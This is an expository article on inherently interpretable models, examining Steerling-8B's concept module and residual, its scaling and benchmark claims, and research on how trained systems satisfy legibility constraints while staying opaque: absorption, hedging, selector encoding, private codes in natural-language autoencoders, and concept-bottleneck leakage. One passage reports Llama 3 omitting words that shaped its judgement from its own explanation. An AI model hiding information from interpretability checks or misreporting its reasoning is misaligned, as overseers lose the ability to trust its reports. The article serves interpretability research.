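*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs trained to use concepts that people can name. The company sells this approach and serves the model through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability does little harm to capability.

Steerling is a diffusion language model that learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens rather than strictly one token at a time. Its main network is an ordinary dense transformer. The new part, the concept module, comes just before the final layer, where the network's representation of each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, h.

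From h, the module computes a strength between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 labelled concepts and 101,196 unlabelled ones. Every concept has a learned direction, and the module adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ  (labelled concepts)

û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ  (unlabelled concepts)

The final layer is linear, so each concept adds a separate amount to the score of every possible token. A concept that would add 4 points to the score of "editor" at full strength adds 2 points at strength 0.5. Researchers can therefore list the concepts that raised the score of a particular word.

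Training combines four losses. The main one is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token. A concept loss compares the labelled strengths with labels for short passages, usually 150 to 256 tokens long. Because those labels don't specify which token expresses the concept, the module computes the probability that it appears at least once:

1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

Ten tokens with a strength of 0.1 each give the passage a probability of 65%. A reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce whatever part of h the correct labelled concepts leave out. An independence loss penalises correlations between the labelled and unlabelled parts. During pretraining, these two losses adjust only the unlabelled half of the module, so they don't directly change the transformer.

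### A sum that gives back the original state

The concepts never rebuild h perfectly, and the module adds the difference back as a residual, ε. The final layer receives

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, where ε = h − k̂ − û

Substituting the second equation into the first gives h̄ = h, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. After training, the final layer therefore receives the same input as it would from the same transformer without a concept module. The split into concepts is also exact for any choice of directions, even random ones, because the residual makes up the difference.

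Several parts of the training discourage information from bypassing the concepts. The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to rebuild what the labelled ones leave out, which pushes the residual towards zero. Dropout randomly removes the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in a shorter second stage called mid-training, so the model can't always rely on it. Mid-training also adds a penalty on correlations between the residual and the labelled concepts. But none of these measures caps the number of bits that can pass through the residual, and they all apply only during training.

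In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described an earlier version with a real bottleneck. The module had no residual term (h̄ = k̂ + û), so anything the concepts failed to rebuild never reached the final layer. They trained models of three sizes with and without the module, found that the accuracy curves almost overlapped, and called interpretability "a fixed tax". Even in this version, much information could bypass the labelled concepts, because the unlabelled ones learned to reproduce whatever the labelled ones missed.

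The later paper tested a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending from four, levelled off at about 0.31, instead of 0.36 with the residual. Guessing would score 0.25, so removing the residual lost nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Madsen and colleagues call the penalty large and persistent, and they kept the residual partly because they didn't know how the penalty would grow with scale.

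It isn't clear why the December models did so much better without a residual. The later design may do worse because it compresses the unlabelled directions to save memory, so together they span only 256 of the state's 4,096 dimensions. In another small test, the uncompressed version relied less on the residual. If the December models used uncompressed directions, their unlabelled concepts could have rebuilt almost any state, and the bottleneck would have had little effect.

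### What the fixed offset describes

Guide Labs measured how the penalty changes with scale by training ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. They trained each of these four types at four compute budgets spanning about three orders of magnitude. At each budget, they trained models of four to six sizes, giving the smaller ones more data, and fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law to these lowest losses, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to a negative exponent. They used another formula to estimate the loss that the models would approach with unlimited compute and data.

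| Type of model | Size of the exponent | Estimated floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, ordinary | 0.060 | 1.86 |
| Next-token, with concepts | 0.070 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion, ordinary | 0.053 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 0.072 | 1.94 |

The "small, fixed offset" in the paper is the change in these exponents. An exponent shows how fast loss falls as compute grows, not how much higher the loss is at the same compute. Two models can have the same exponent while one always has a higher loss. The concept models also had slightly larger compute budgets than the ordinary ones, so the best losses were not measured at equal compute.

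Ismail and colleagues described the penalty in their earlier models as a modest, constant rise in loss at equal compute. But with a scaling exponent of 0.060, a model whose loss is only 5% higher needs about 2.3 times as much compute to eliminate the difference.

In the table, the concept models improve faster and have lower floors, but this doesn't establish that concepts eventually make a model better. Madsen and colleagues think the concept models' progress looks faster than it was because the smallest ones started at an unfair disadvantage. The concept module made up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, and that share shrank as the models grew. The floors are too uncertain to settle the question, with a 90% range of about 0.5 to 1.6 nats for the next-token concept model.

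The overhead falls to about 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and the paper projects less than 1% in the largest models if the concept library stays the same size. Most of the 4% comes from two tables, each with 33,732 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 138 million weights. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts. At this width, a million labelled concepts would need about 8 billion weights, as many as all of Steerling-8B has, unless the company found a way to compress the tables.

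The fits still had some predictive value. The formula with a floor, fitted to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This shows that the loss of concept models falls fairly regularly with scale. To measure any capability penalty from the concepts, Guide Labs would need to compare Steerling with an 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way but without a concept module.

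### Steerling against other models

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with open models of similar size from other developers, rather than with a twin trained without the constraint. Each of those models was trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling. The table gives average scores in percent, over seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

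| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling's base version scores about 11% below the average of the other six models, which the paper describes as within about 10% of its peers. It scores 23% below OLMo 2, the best of the six. After instruction tuning, Steerling scores about 26% below the average of the five models in the comparison.

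The concept module is not responsible for all of this. Steerling had less compute, and its developers found problems in their training run that had little to do with concepts. They had hidden too many tokens late in pretraining, which hurt the model's general knowledge, and had included too little mathematics and code. Mid-training repaired some of the damage, raising the score on a school mathematics test from 14% to 44%. Because of these differences, the comparison also cannot show that the concepts reduced performance only slightly. It does establish that a model with this module can reach the level of ordinary models from 2023.

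### What the four metrics establish

Guide Labs also tracked four measures of interpretability. In the small models, all four improved with compute.

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between labelled and unlabelled parts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better, at most 1) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
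| Match between concepts and words (higher is better, 1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the module recognises concepts, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. In a held-out test, the program that labelled the training text assigned about eight concepts per passage. If the passages used here had the same number, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of 0.0022.

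Concept contribution is the most important figure for whether the concepts do any work. It measures how much of a token's score comes from the concepts:

(|labelled| + |unlabelled|) / (|labelled| + |unlabelled| + |residual|)

A value of 0.88 means that the residual accounts for only 12% of the total by size, which suggests that the reconstruction loss and dropout worked as intended. But the formula adds the labelled and unlabelled parts together. A model could score 0.88 with 80% from concepts that people have named, or with 5%, and a person could understand far more of the first model than the second.

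Large contributions can also cancel out. If the labelled concepts add 5 points to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' combined contribution is 0.91, yet the final score equals the residual. A more direct test would be to remove the residual from the finished model and measure how much its loss rises, then remove the unlabelled concepts as well and measure again. The second measurement would show how well the model can predict text from named concepts alone.

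Each labelled concept makes certain words more likely. For the last measure, a language model rates how well those words fit the concept's name, and the average is close to 4 out of 5. Pretraining did not directly reward this match, so the ratings suggest that many of the directions mean roughly what their names imply.

Changing the directions gives stronger evidence. When Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the pretrained model's internal state, the resulting text scored 1.07 out of 2 for the concept's presence, as rated by a language model, compared with 0.03 without the change. Text generated by asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 but was more fluent. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however large the change. Guide Labs then added training on such changes, and both the concept and fluency scores were higher after mid-training.

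### Whether people recognise the concepts

The labelled concepts came from an automated process in which a language model wrote tags for 44 million passages and software grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning. The model then named the groups, and the team merged near-duplicates. This process could easily produce names that sound sensible but don't correspond to anything a person would recognise, so Guide Labs ran a study with human readers.

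Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept and had to name the concept without being shown any names. Across 100 concepts, they judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and to be incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names taken from similar but incorrect concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

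The study is small but well designed, and it supports the claim that most of the names make sense. But it tested the library, not Steerling, and a good name for a group of passages doesn't guarantee that the matching unit in the model responds to those passages and no others.

### Why both results can be true

OpenAI's constraint applies to every layer, so a person can follow the string circuit from the opening quotation mark to the closing one. Steerling's module explains only the last step. It may show that a concept such as "contract law" made a word more likely, but the computation that identifies the passage's topic happens in the dense transformer underneath, which is as unreadable as usual. Madsen and colleagues say they don't offer an explanation of the whole model.

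The results agree more than the headlines suggest. In OpenAI's models, allowing fewer connections raised the loss. In Guide Labs's tests, removing the residual also raised the loss, and the company responded by putting it back. The result with a small capability penalty comes from a design whose constraint rarely keeps any information from the final layer. That result is still useful because it shows that a model can learn to send most of its prediction through a structured layer, but it doesn't show that a strict limit on information would sacrifice little capability.

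The two approaches also respond differently to more data. Longer training brought each concept's words closer to its name in Steerling's design, but made the circuits larger in the weight-sparse models. One might expect this if a model can become more complicated inside while its final layer becomes tidier.

Other designs from 2026 put the structure in different places. PRISM, which Madsen and colleagues describe as much smaller than Steerling, builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Drori's sparse model has a sparse core and a dense output layer, nearly the reverse of Steerling. According to the individual-weight study, this model loses less performance than a fully sparse one, and the 9.6% of weights with reliable rules came from its sparse part.

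## How a model can meet the limit and stay opaque

Nobody has a formula for legibility, so developers train models on a measurable proxy that they hope correlates with it, such as having few active units. Training then finds whatever weights score best, and some of those meet the limit without making the model easier to read. Here, "gaming" the constraint means only this effect and implies no intent by the model. Barez and colleagues list the "proxy fidelity problem" among their field's open problems. Researchers have documented at least four forms of it, each with at least a partial remedy.

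### Information below the resolution of the measurement

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that networks first fit their training data and then compress it, losing information about the input. Their evidence was an estimate of mutual information that fell during training, although the true mutual information could not have fallen.

A layer without noise gives each input one output. If its activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is, different inputs normally get different outputs, so the output identifies the input. Goldfeld and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the true mutual information between the input and the output is then infinite for continuous inputs. For a finite dataset, it equals the entropy of the data, whatever the weights are. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 12 bits before, during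 and after training.

Earlier studies got changing estimates because they sorted each neuron's output into bins and measured the information in the bin numbers. Suppose a tanh neuron receives −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the four periods of the day. Its outputs are about −0.91, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.91. With bins half a unit wide, each output has its own bin, so the estimate is 2 bits. If training makes the weights four times as large, the outputs move to about −1.00, −0.96, 0.96 and 1.00. These fill only two bins, so the estimate drops to 1 bit. But the next layer receives the outputs themselves, which still distinguish all four periods. With bins a hundredth of a unit wide, the estimate would have stayed at 2 bits.

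Andrew Saxe and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with tanh neurons, whose output levels off at both ends, appeared to compress, while networks with ReLU neurons did not. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews this result and also attributes the apparent compression to the levelling off.

The dispute continued in later papers. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression with a more flexible way of estimating information, and *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites a study that observed it in networks trained on ImageNet. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computes the information exactly by using networks whose neurons can take only a limited number of values. It found compression in the output layer, but larger networks lost no information even at low precision.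 This is plausible because ten neurons with 16 possible values each have about a trillion joint states, so two inputs will rarely share one. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) notes that researchers have verified the theory only in tiny networks or special kinds of model.

A penalty on a binned estimate of information would reward pushing neurons to their extremes, which discards no information. Adding noise that the next layer also receives fixes this. Goldfeld's group studies networks with such noise built in, where the true amount of information is finite and depends on the weights.

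Noise alone doesn't limit information, however, because a network can make its signal larger. With noise of variance 1, a normally distributed signal of variance 1 conveys half a bit, and one of variance 100 conveys 3.3 bits. The variational bottleneck's penalty also discourages large signals, but it caps the bits only while the noise is on. If an engineer turns the noise off after training to get steadier predictions, the layer becomes deterministic again.

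### Small signals that a later step amplifies

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons readable by replacing the activation function in a language model's MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's activations into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives much larger shares to larger activations. A feature concentrated in one neuron passes through almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favours features that have a neuron to themselves, but it is a soft sparsity constraint and doesn't limit how many bits the layer can carry.

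On its own, the change seemed to make neurons much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. The team then added layer normalisation after the new function. This step subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. It restored performance, and each model from 10 million to about 50 billion parameters did as well as an ordinary one within 5% of its size. Results on most downstream tests were similar, although the new models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia.

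The normalisation also reverses the suppression, which undermines the apparent legibility without a capability penalty. Suppose a feature is spread over four of eight neurons, with activations (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The new function reduces each 1 to 0.18, but normalisation then produces (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), exactly what it would have produced from the original activations.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale, so the total that the softmax divides by has no effect on what the model computes. It changes only the numbers between the two steps, which are the ones the researchers tried to interpret. The exponential inside the softmax still increases large activations more than small ones, so some features probably are represented by single neurons.

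To test readability, members of the team spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They marked it as readable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of readable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. The team tested 60 neurons from each version, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Adding normalisation without the new function gave about half the benefit in the one model where the team tried it.

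The team also looked for the suppressed features. One neuron responded strongly to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. A researcher sorted about a thousand examples and found that, after normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blind, but its result fits the recovery in performance. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the design may make some features readable and others even harder to find, but they still considered it an improvement on balance.

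They later lost confidence in the readability test as well. A neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active, and a design that favours clean strong activations makes the test less informative. Their later work examines activations of every strength. Another possible remedy is to add noise before the normalisation, which would then amplify the noise along with the signal. A suppressed feature would really lose information, although performance would presumably fall again. (Steerling's residual has a similar effect without any disguise, since it openly returns to the final layer whatever the concepts leave out.)

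### Sparse entries whose meanings shift

Shrinking activations doesn't help a top-k autoencoder to meet its cap on active entries, but training can save entries by changing what they represent.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied how sparse autoencoders represent the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B. In a dictionary of about 16,000 entries, one entry looked like a detector for words that start with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1, a score lowered both by firing on the wrong words and by missing the right ones. But it did not fire on "short". An entry that responded to variants of the word "short" fired instead.

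Training for sparsity favors this arrangement. Whenever "short" occurs, so does "starts with S", and a readable dictionary would need two active entries to show both. If the direction of the "short" entry also includes the first-letter feature, that entry alone can reconstruct the activation. With perpendicular features of length 1, this cuts the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. The general "starts with S" entry then has to be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include the first-letter feature twice. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. In a toy model with four features and four entries, the autoencoder recovered every feature when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another.

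The language model depended on the absorbed information. The "short" entry's direction had only about a fifth of the general entry's similarity to the first-letter direction, but the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers had already removed the entry's first-letter component.

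"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, so tightening the limit made the problem worse. This matters most for anyone who wants to use an entry to detect a particular behavior. An entry that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on one common type of deception because that type has its own entry.

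Narrowing the dictionary causes a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when there are too few entries, each one mixes in parts of related features. Suppose there is only one entry, and a general feature occurs alone 20% of the time and with a specific feature another 5%. If the entry points exactly along the general feature, the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting it 13 degrees towards the specific feature reduces the error to 0.038. The best entry therefore contains about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one, which is roughly what their trained autoencoder learned. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the mixed entry fires no more often than the pure one.

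| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Both features have entries | One feature has no entry |
| What rewards it | Fewer active entries | Lower reconstruction error |
| What a person sees | A general entry with unexplained gaps | An entry contaminated by related features |
| Where it is worse | Wide dictionaries | Narrow dictionaries |
| What it requires | One feature that occurs only with another | Any correlation between features |

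In autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 entries, hedging fell sharply as the dictionary grew but never reached zero.

The nested Matryoshka design is the best-known remedy for absorption, because a gap in a general entry raises the error of the small inner dictionaries. But those dictionaries are also narrow, which makes hedging worse. Absorption removes some of the specific feature from the general entry and hedging adds some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two effects by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in training.

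This nearly cancelled both errors in a toy example. The 2025 paper's experiment on Gemma-2-2B used five nested dictionaries, each with 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This did better than both the ordinary design and the standard nested design on three measures, though one of them is a test that Chanin's 2026 audit recommended abandoning. The 2025 paper also shows that a single weight can't always balance every pair of features.

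Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that description length may avoid undesirable splitting of features, but on its own it doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. Suppose a general feature is present 25% of the time and a specific one 5% of the time, always with the general one. Ignoring feature strengths and coding each entry separately, the readable dictionary needs 1.10 bits per token and the absorbing one only 1.01. A hierarchical code, which mentions the specific feature only when the general one is present, reduces the readable dictionary to 0.99 bits, the minimum for any code here. The absorbing dictionary can reach the same minimum with a similar code, so description length then favours neither. The hierarchical designs that Ayonrinde and colleagues propose would need to build a preference for the readable dictionary into their structure.

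### An answer encoded in the choice of what to reveal

Some methods explain a prediction by showing which parts of the input matter. They do this by putting a sparsity constraint on the input. A selector network sees the whole input and picks a few parts, and a predictor network has to give the answer from those parts alone. If a few pixels are enough to recognise a digit, they presumably contain the evidence.

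However, the choice of pixel also carries information. Picking one pixel out of 784 can convey log₂ 784, or 9.6 bits, and naming a digit takes only 3.3 bits. When the two networks train together, they can develop a code in which, say, a certain corner pixel means "seven", even if that pixel is black in every image.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this happens. L2X, a method allowed to reveal one pixel per image, identified 96.0% of handwritten digits. They then trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random selections of pixels, so it could learn what pixel values indicate about the digit but not what a method's choice of pixels indicates. Given L2X's pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. In the same test, accuracy for INVASE, which penalises the number of revealed pixels instead of fixing it, fell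 from 93.1% to 50.3%.

They also proved that the penalty pushes training towards such codes. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many input features as classes, the best solution for a jointly trained method reveals at most one feature.

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections too, so that it can't adapt to the selector. Its accuracy on digits was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with the evaluator. They also tested the methods on detecting an enlarged heart in chest x-rays. Two radiologists ranked the explanations from four methods for 50 images by whether each showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

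A subtler kind of encoding shows relevant evidence but hides why it is relevant. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example with three fair coins, a, b and c. The label has a 90% chance of matching a if c is heads, and a 90% chance of matching b if c is tails. An explanation that shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails looks sensible, but its choice of coin also reveals c. If you know only that a is heads, the chance that the label is heads is 70%. If you also know that the explanation chose to show a, c must be heads, and the chance rises to 90%.

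More generally, they say an explanation encodes if the label still depends on which inputs the explanation selected, even when the values of those inputs are known. They measure this dependence as the mutual information between the label and the selection, given those values. It is about 0.15 bits in the coin example.

The definition exposes weaknesses in existing tests. ROAR and FRESH remove the selected inputs and check whether the rest can still predict the label, and both give the coin explanation a perfect score. EVAL-X does better, because the explanation with the highest possible score never encodes. But when a size limit rules that explanation out, an encoding explanation can outscore a non-encoding one. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the measured dependence from the EVAL-X score. They prove that with a large enough multiple, every encoding explanation scores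 below every non-encoding one. In practice, trained models estimate the dependence, and their estimates can be wrong.

Researchers found that REAL-X, a method designed to prevent encoding, can still encode when the limit is too small for the true explanation. In one task, a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label, so the correct explanation needed both the coloured patch and a patch showing the relevant animal. When REAL-X was allowed only one patch, it always showed the relevant animal and left out the colour.

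A language model can do the same without any selector training. Puli's group asked Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, to judge film reviews and select the words it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. On more than 70% of the data, the model selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that showed which adjective did so, although the group had told it to include every word that influenced the selection.

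Ordinary sentences can also carry a private code. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The hope is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must be true. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested this on a released pair of models for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Dingeto changed specific claims in the descriptions one at a time, only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The test misses some claims that do matter, so the true share is probably higher. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the score only a little, while masking their content words lowered it a lot, so the general topic seems to account for most of the score.

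In an artificial setting where the true content was known, Dingeto found codes in all five standard training runs. The descriptions included false statements that the reconstruction depended on. When an independently trained model did the reconstruction, the share of false statements that affected it fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study with additional linear classifiers that keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial setting, this raised the loss by 0.001 nats. The codes disappeared, and new descriptions stated the chosen facts almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, the loss rose by about 0.01 nats, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. New linear classifiers could read the chosen facts reliably, but the descriptions stated them correctly only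 44–46% of the time. The method also requires someone to choose the facts in advance.

### Which limits are harder to get round

In each of these cases, the part of the system that receives a message can use more than the measurement counts or a person sees. The next layer receives exact numbers, while the estimate uses only bins. It also receives amplified activations, while the researcher looks at suppressed ones. An autoencoder's decoder supplies the first letter whenever the "short" entry fires. A predictor trained alongside a selector can treat a black pixel as a seven. Independent evaluators expose so much because they haven't trained with the network that produces the message.

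Limits on the size of activations are probably the easiest to evade, because a later step can rescale the activations. A cap on the number of active entries or revealed inputs is harder to evade numerically, but what each one means can still shift, and the choice of which ones to use can carry a lot of information. Removing connections is more robust because a missing weight transmits nothing, however the activations are scaled, but the remaining weights can still serve several purposes.

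A noisy channel with a penalty on bits is the hardest limit to exceed, because no code can get more information through than the channel allows. But it limits only the amount of information. A bit limit would count the 9.6 bits in the choice of pixel, but it would have to be below 3.3 bits to stop that choice from identifying the digit. A readable message couldn't reliably identify the digit under that limit either. Developers who want to keep the answer and exclude the private code have to constrain what the message means as well as its length. Human labels are the most direct way to do that, although a labelled unit can still carry information that its label doesn't describe.

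## Concept layers and the information that leaks through them

In a concept bottleneck model, one network turns a photograph into a score for each labelled concept, and a second network predicts the answer from those scores alone. Researchers have found that the scores carry extra information, called leakage, even though people choose what each score should mean before training starts, which seems to protect well against gaming. Leakage has been measured more closely than most other ways around an information limit.

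### Training the two networks

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training such a model. In independent training, the first network learns to predict the concepts from photographs, and the second learns to predict the answer from the human labels. The second network doesn't receive the first one's scores until the model is in use. In sequential training, it learns from the first network's finished scores. In joint training, both networks learn at once, and the model minimises

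task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

On CUB, the standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the best model used joint training with λ at 0.01 and had an error rate of 19.9%. Independent training gave 24.0% and sequential training 24.3%. Since sequential training did no better than independent training, joint training probably does better because it lets the task reshape the scores. Koh and colleagues also say that joint training may modify the concepts to improve the final prediction.

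Overriding a predicted concept, as in the radiologist's bone spur example, is called an intervention. This is harder when a unit outputs real-valued scores, because no single score means "yes". The usual workaround is to set the unit to the 95th percentile of the scores it normally outputs for "yes" and to the 5th percentile for "no".

### What a score of 0.83 can carry

Suppose a collection has four equally common species, and the model has a unit for "has black wings". The scores below are invented.

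| Species | Black wings | Forked tail | Score for "black wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Yes | Yes | 0.97 |
| Crow | Yes | No | 0.83 |
| Tern | No | Yes | 0.03 |
| Dove | No | No | 0.17 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the unit's concept accuracy is 100%. The label "black wings" carries 1 bit about the species, but the score carries 2 bits, enough to identify it. A person would take 0.83 to mean "probably has black wings", but the next network can use it to classify the bird as a crow.

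Joint training rewards this leak. These scores raise the average concept loss by 0.08 nats compared with giving 0.97 to both black-winged species and 0.03 to the others, but the extra bit about the species can lower the task loss by 0.69 nats. The leak can therefore lower the total loss for any λ below about 9, and Koh's group used 0.01. A larger λ would only push the scores closer together. Using 0.95 for the crow and 0.05 for the dove would add 0.01 nats to the concept loss, and without noise the next network could still tell the species apart.

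A score of 0.83 can also be innocent, for instance if the wings are in shadow. The number alone doesn't show which it is.

"Hard" concept models pass on only yes or no for each concept, so 0.83 and 0.97 both become "yes". They can still leak a little through consistent mistakes. If the first network always misses the black wings of one species, its wrong "no" helps identify that species. Independent training stops the second network from learning to use such mistakes.

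### Measuring the leak

Write Cᵢ for a concept's true label, Ĉᵢ for the model's score and Y for the target. Task leakage means that the score reveals more about the target than the label does:

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)

Inter-concept leakage means that it reveals more about some other concept than the label does:

I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

In the bird example, the score for black wings contains one bit about whether the wings are black and one bit about whether the tail is forked. The label contains no information about the tail.

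Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) turned these definitions into scores in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For task leakage, they divide the excess information by the target's entropy and average over the concepts, which gives 0.5 for the black-wings unit. They then compared pairs of models that look the same on ordinary tests. In one pair, trained on synthetic images of 3D shapes, both models predicted every concept and every target correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still predicted every target correctly, while the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. The only stated difference between them was λ, which was 0.1 for the model that stayed accurate and 0.01 for the other.

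Raising λ reduced leakage in their experiments but never eliminated it, and the models often failed to learn the task properly when λ was above about 10. Removing some of the concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 kinds of model. Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 kinds when the final network was too simple to combine the concepts correctly.

On CUB, the task leakage score had a correlation of 0.72 with how badly models did under intervention, compared with 0.44 for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. On images of skin lesions, the correlations were 0.49 and −0.06, so even the task leakage score left most of the variation unexplained.

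It also examines one unit at a time, so it counts the forked tail as a leak even if "forked tail" is another concept on the list. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead uses I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information about Y that all the scores together add to all the labels. With both wings and tail on the list, this is zero for the four birds, because the two labels already identify the species. A model's units can therefore differ from what their names suggest even when the model has learned nothing beyond what people have labelled. The paper estimates the quantity by training one classifier on the labels and another on the labels plus the scores, then comparing their losses. The estimates depend on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which the true value can't be.

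Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a cruder test that needs no estimate of information. The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a lorry might have the labels of a rose. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A hard concept model scored 1%. A "label-free" model, which gets its concept scores from an image-and-text network instead of from people, scored 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels. Its 892 real-valued scores could presumably carry most of the information in the underlying image network's output, whatever the scores were named.

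### A bottleneck that was never there

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing limits the unit to that information, so it could encode the whole photograph and still have a perfect concept loss.

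Their remedy is to penalise the information a unit Zⱼ carries about the input beyond its own concept, I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ). They add noise with a variance of 1 to each unit and set a target value for each label, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If μ(x) is the unit's value before the noise, the penalty for an image in which the concept is present is

½ (μ(x) − 3)²

This is the variational bottleneck's penalty, except that the reference distribution depends on the label. On average, it is therefore also an upper bound on the information it measures.

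In the bird example, scores of 0.97 and 0.83 correspond to values of about 3.5 and 1.6 before conversion into probabilities. With the noise added, those values would convey a little under half a bit about whether a black-winged bird is a swift or a crow, and the average penalty would be about 0.8 bits. Leaked information can't improve the prediction by more bits than it adds to the penalty, so in theory leaking should never give a net benefit if the penalty has a weight of 1 or more.

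Almudévar and colleagues tested this by leaving some relevant factors out of the concept list. They measured how much the units reduced uncertainty about the omitted factors, beyond what the listed concepts already revealed.

| Images | Hidden information, ordinary model | Hidden information, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
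| Shapes3D (synthetic rooms) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
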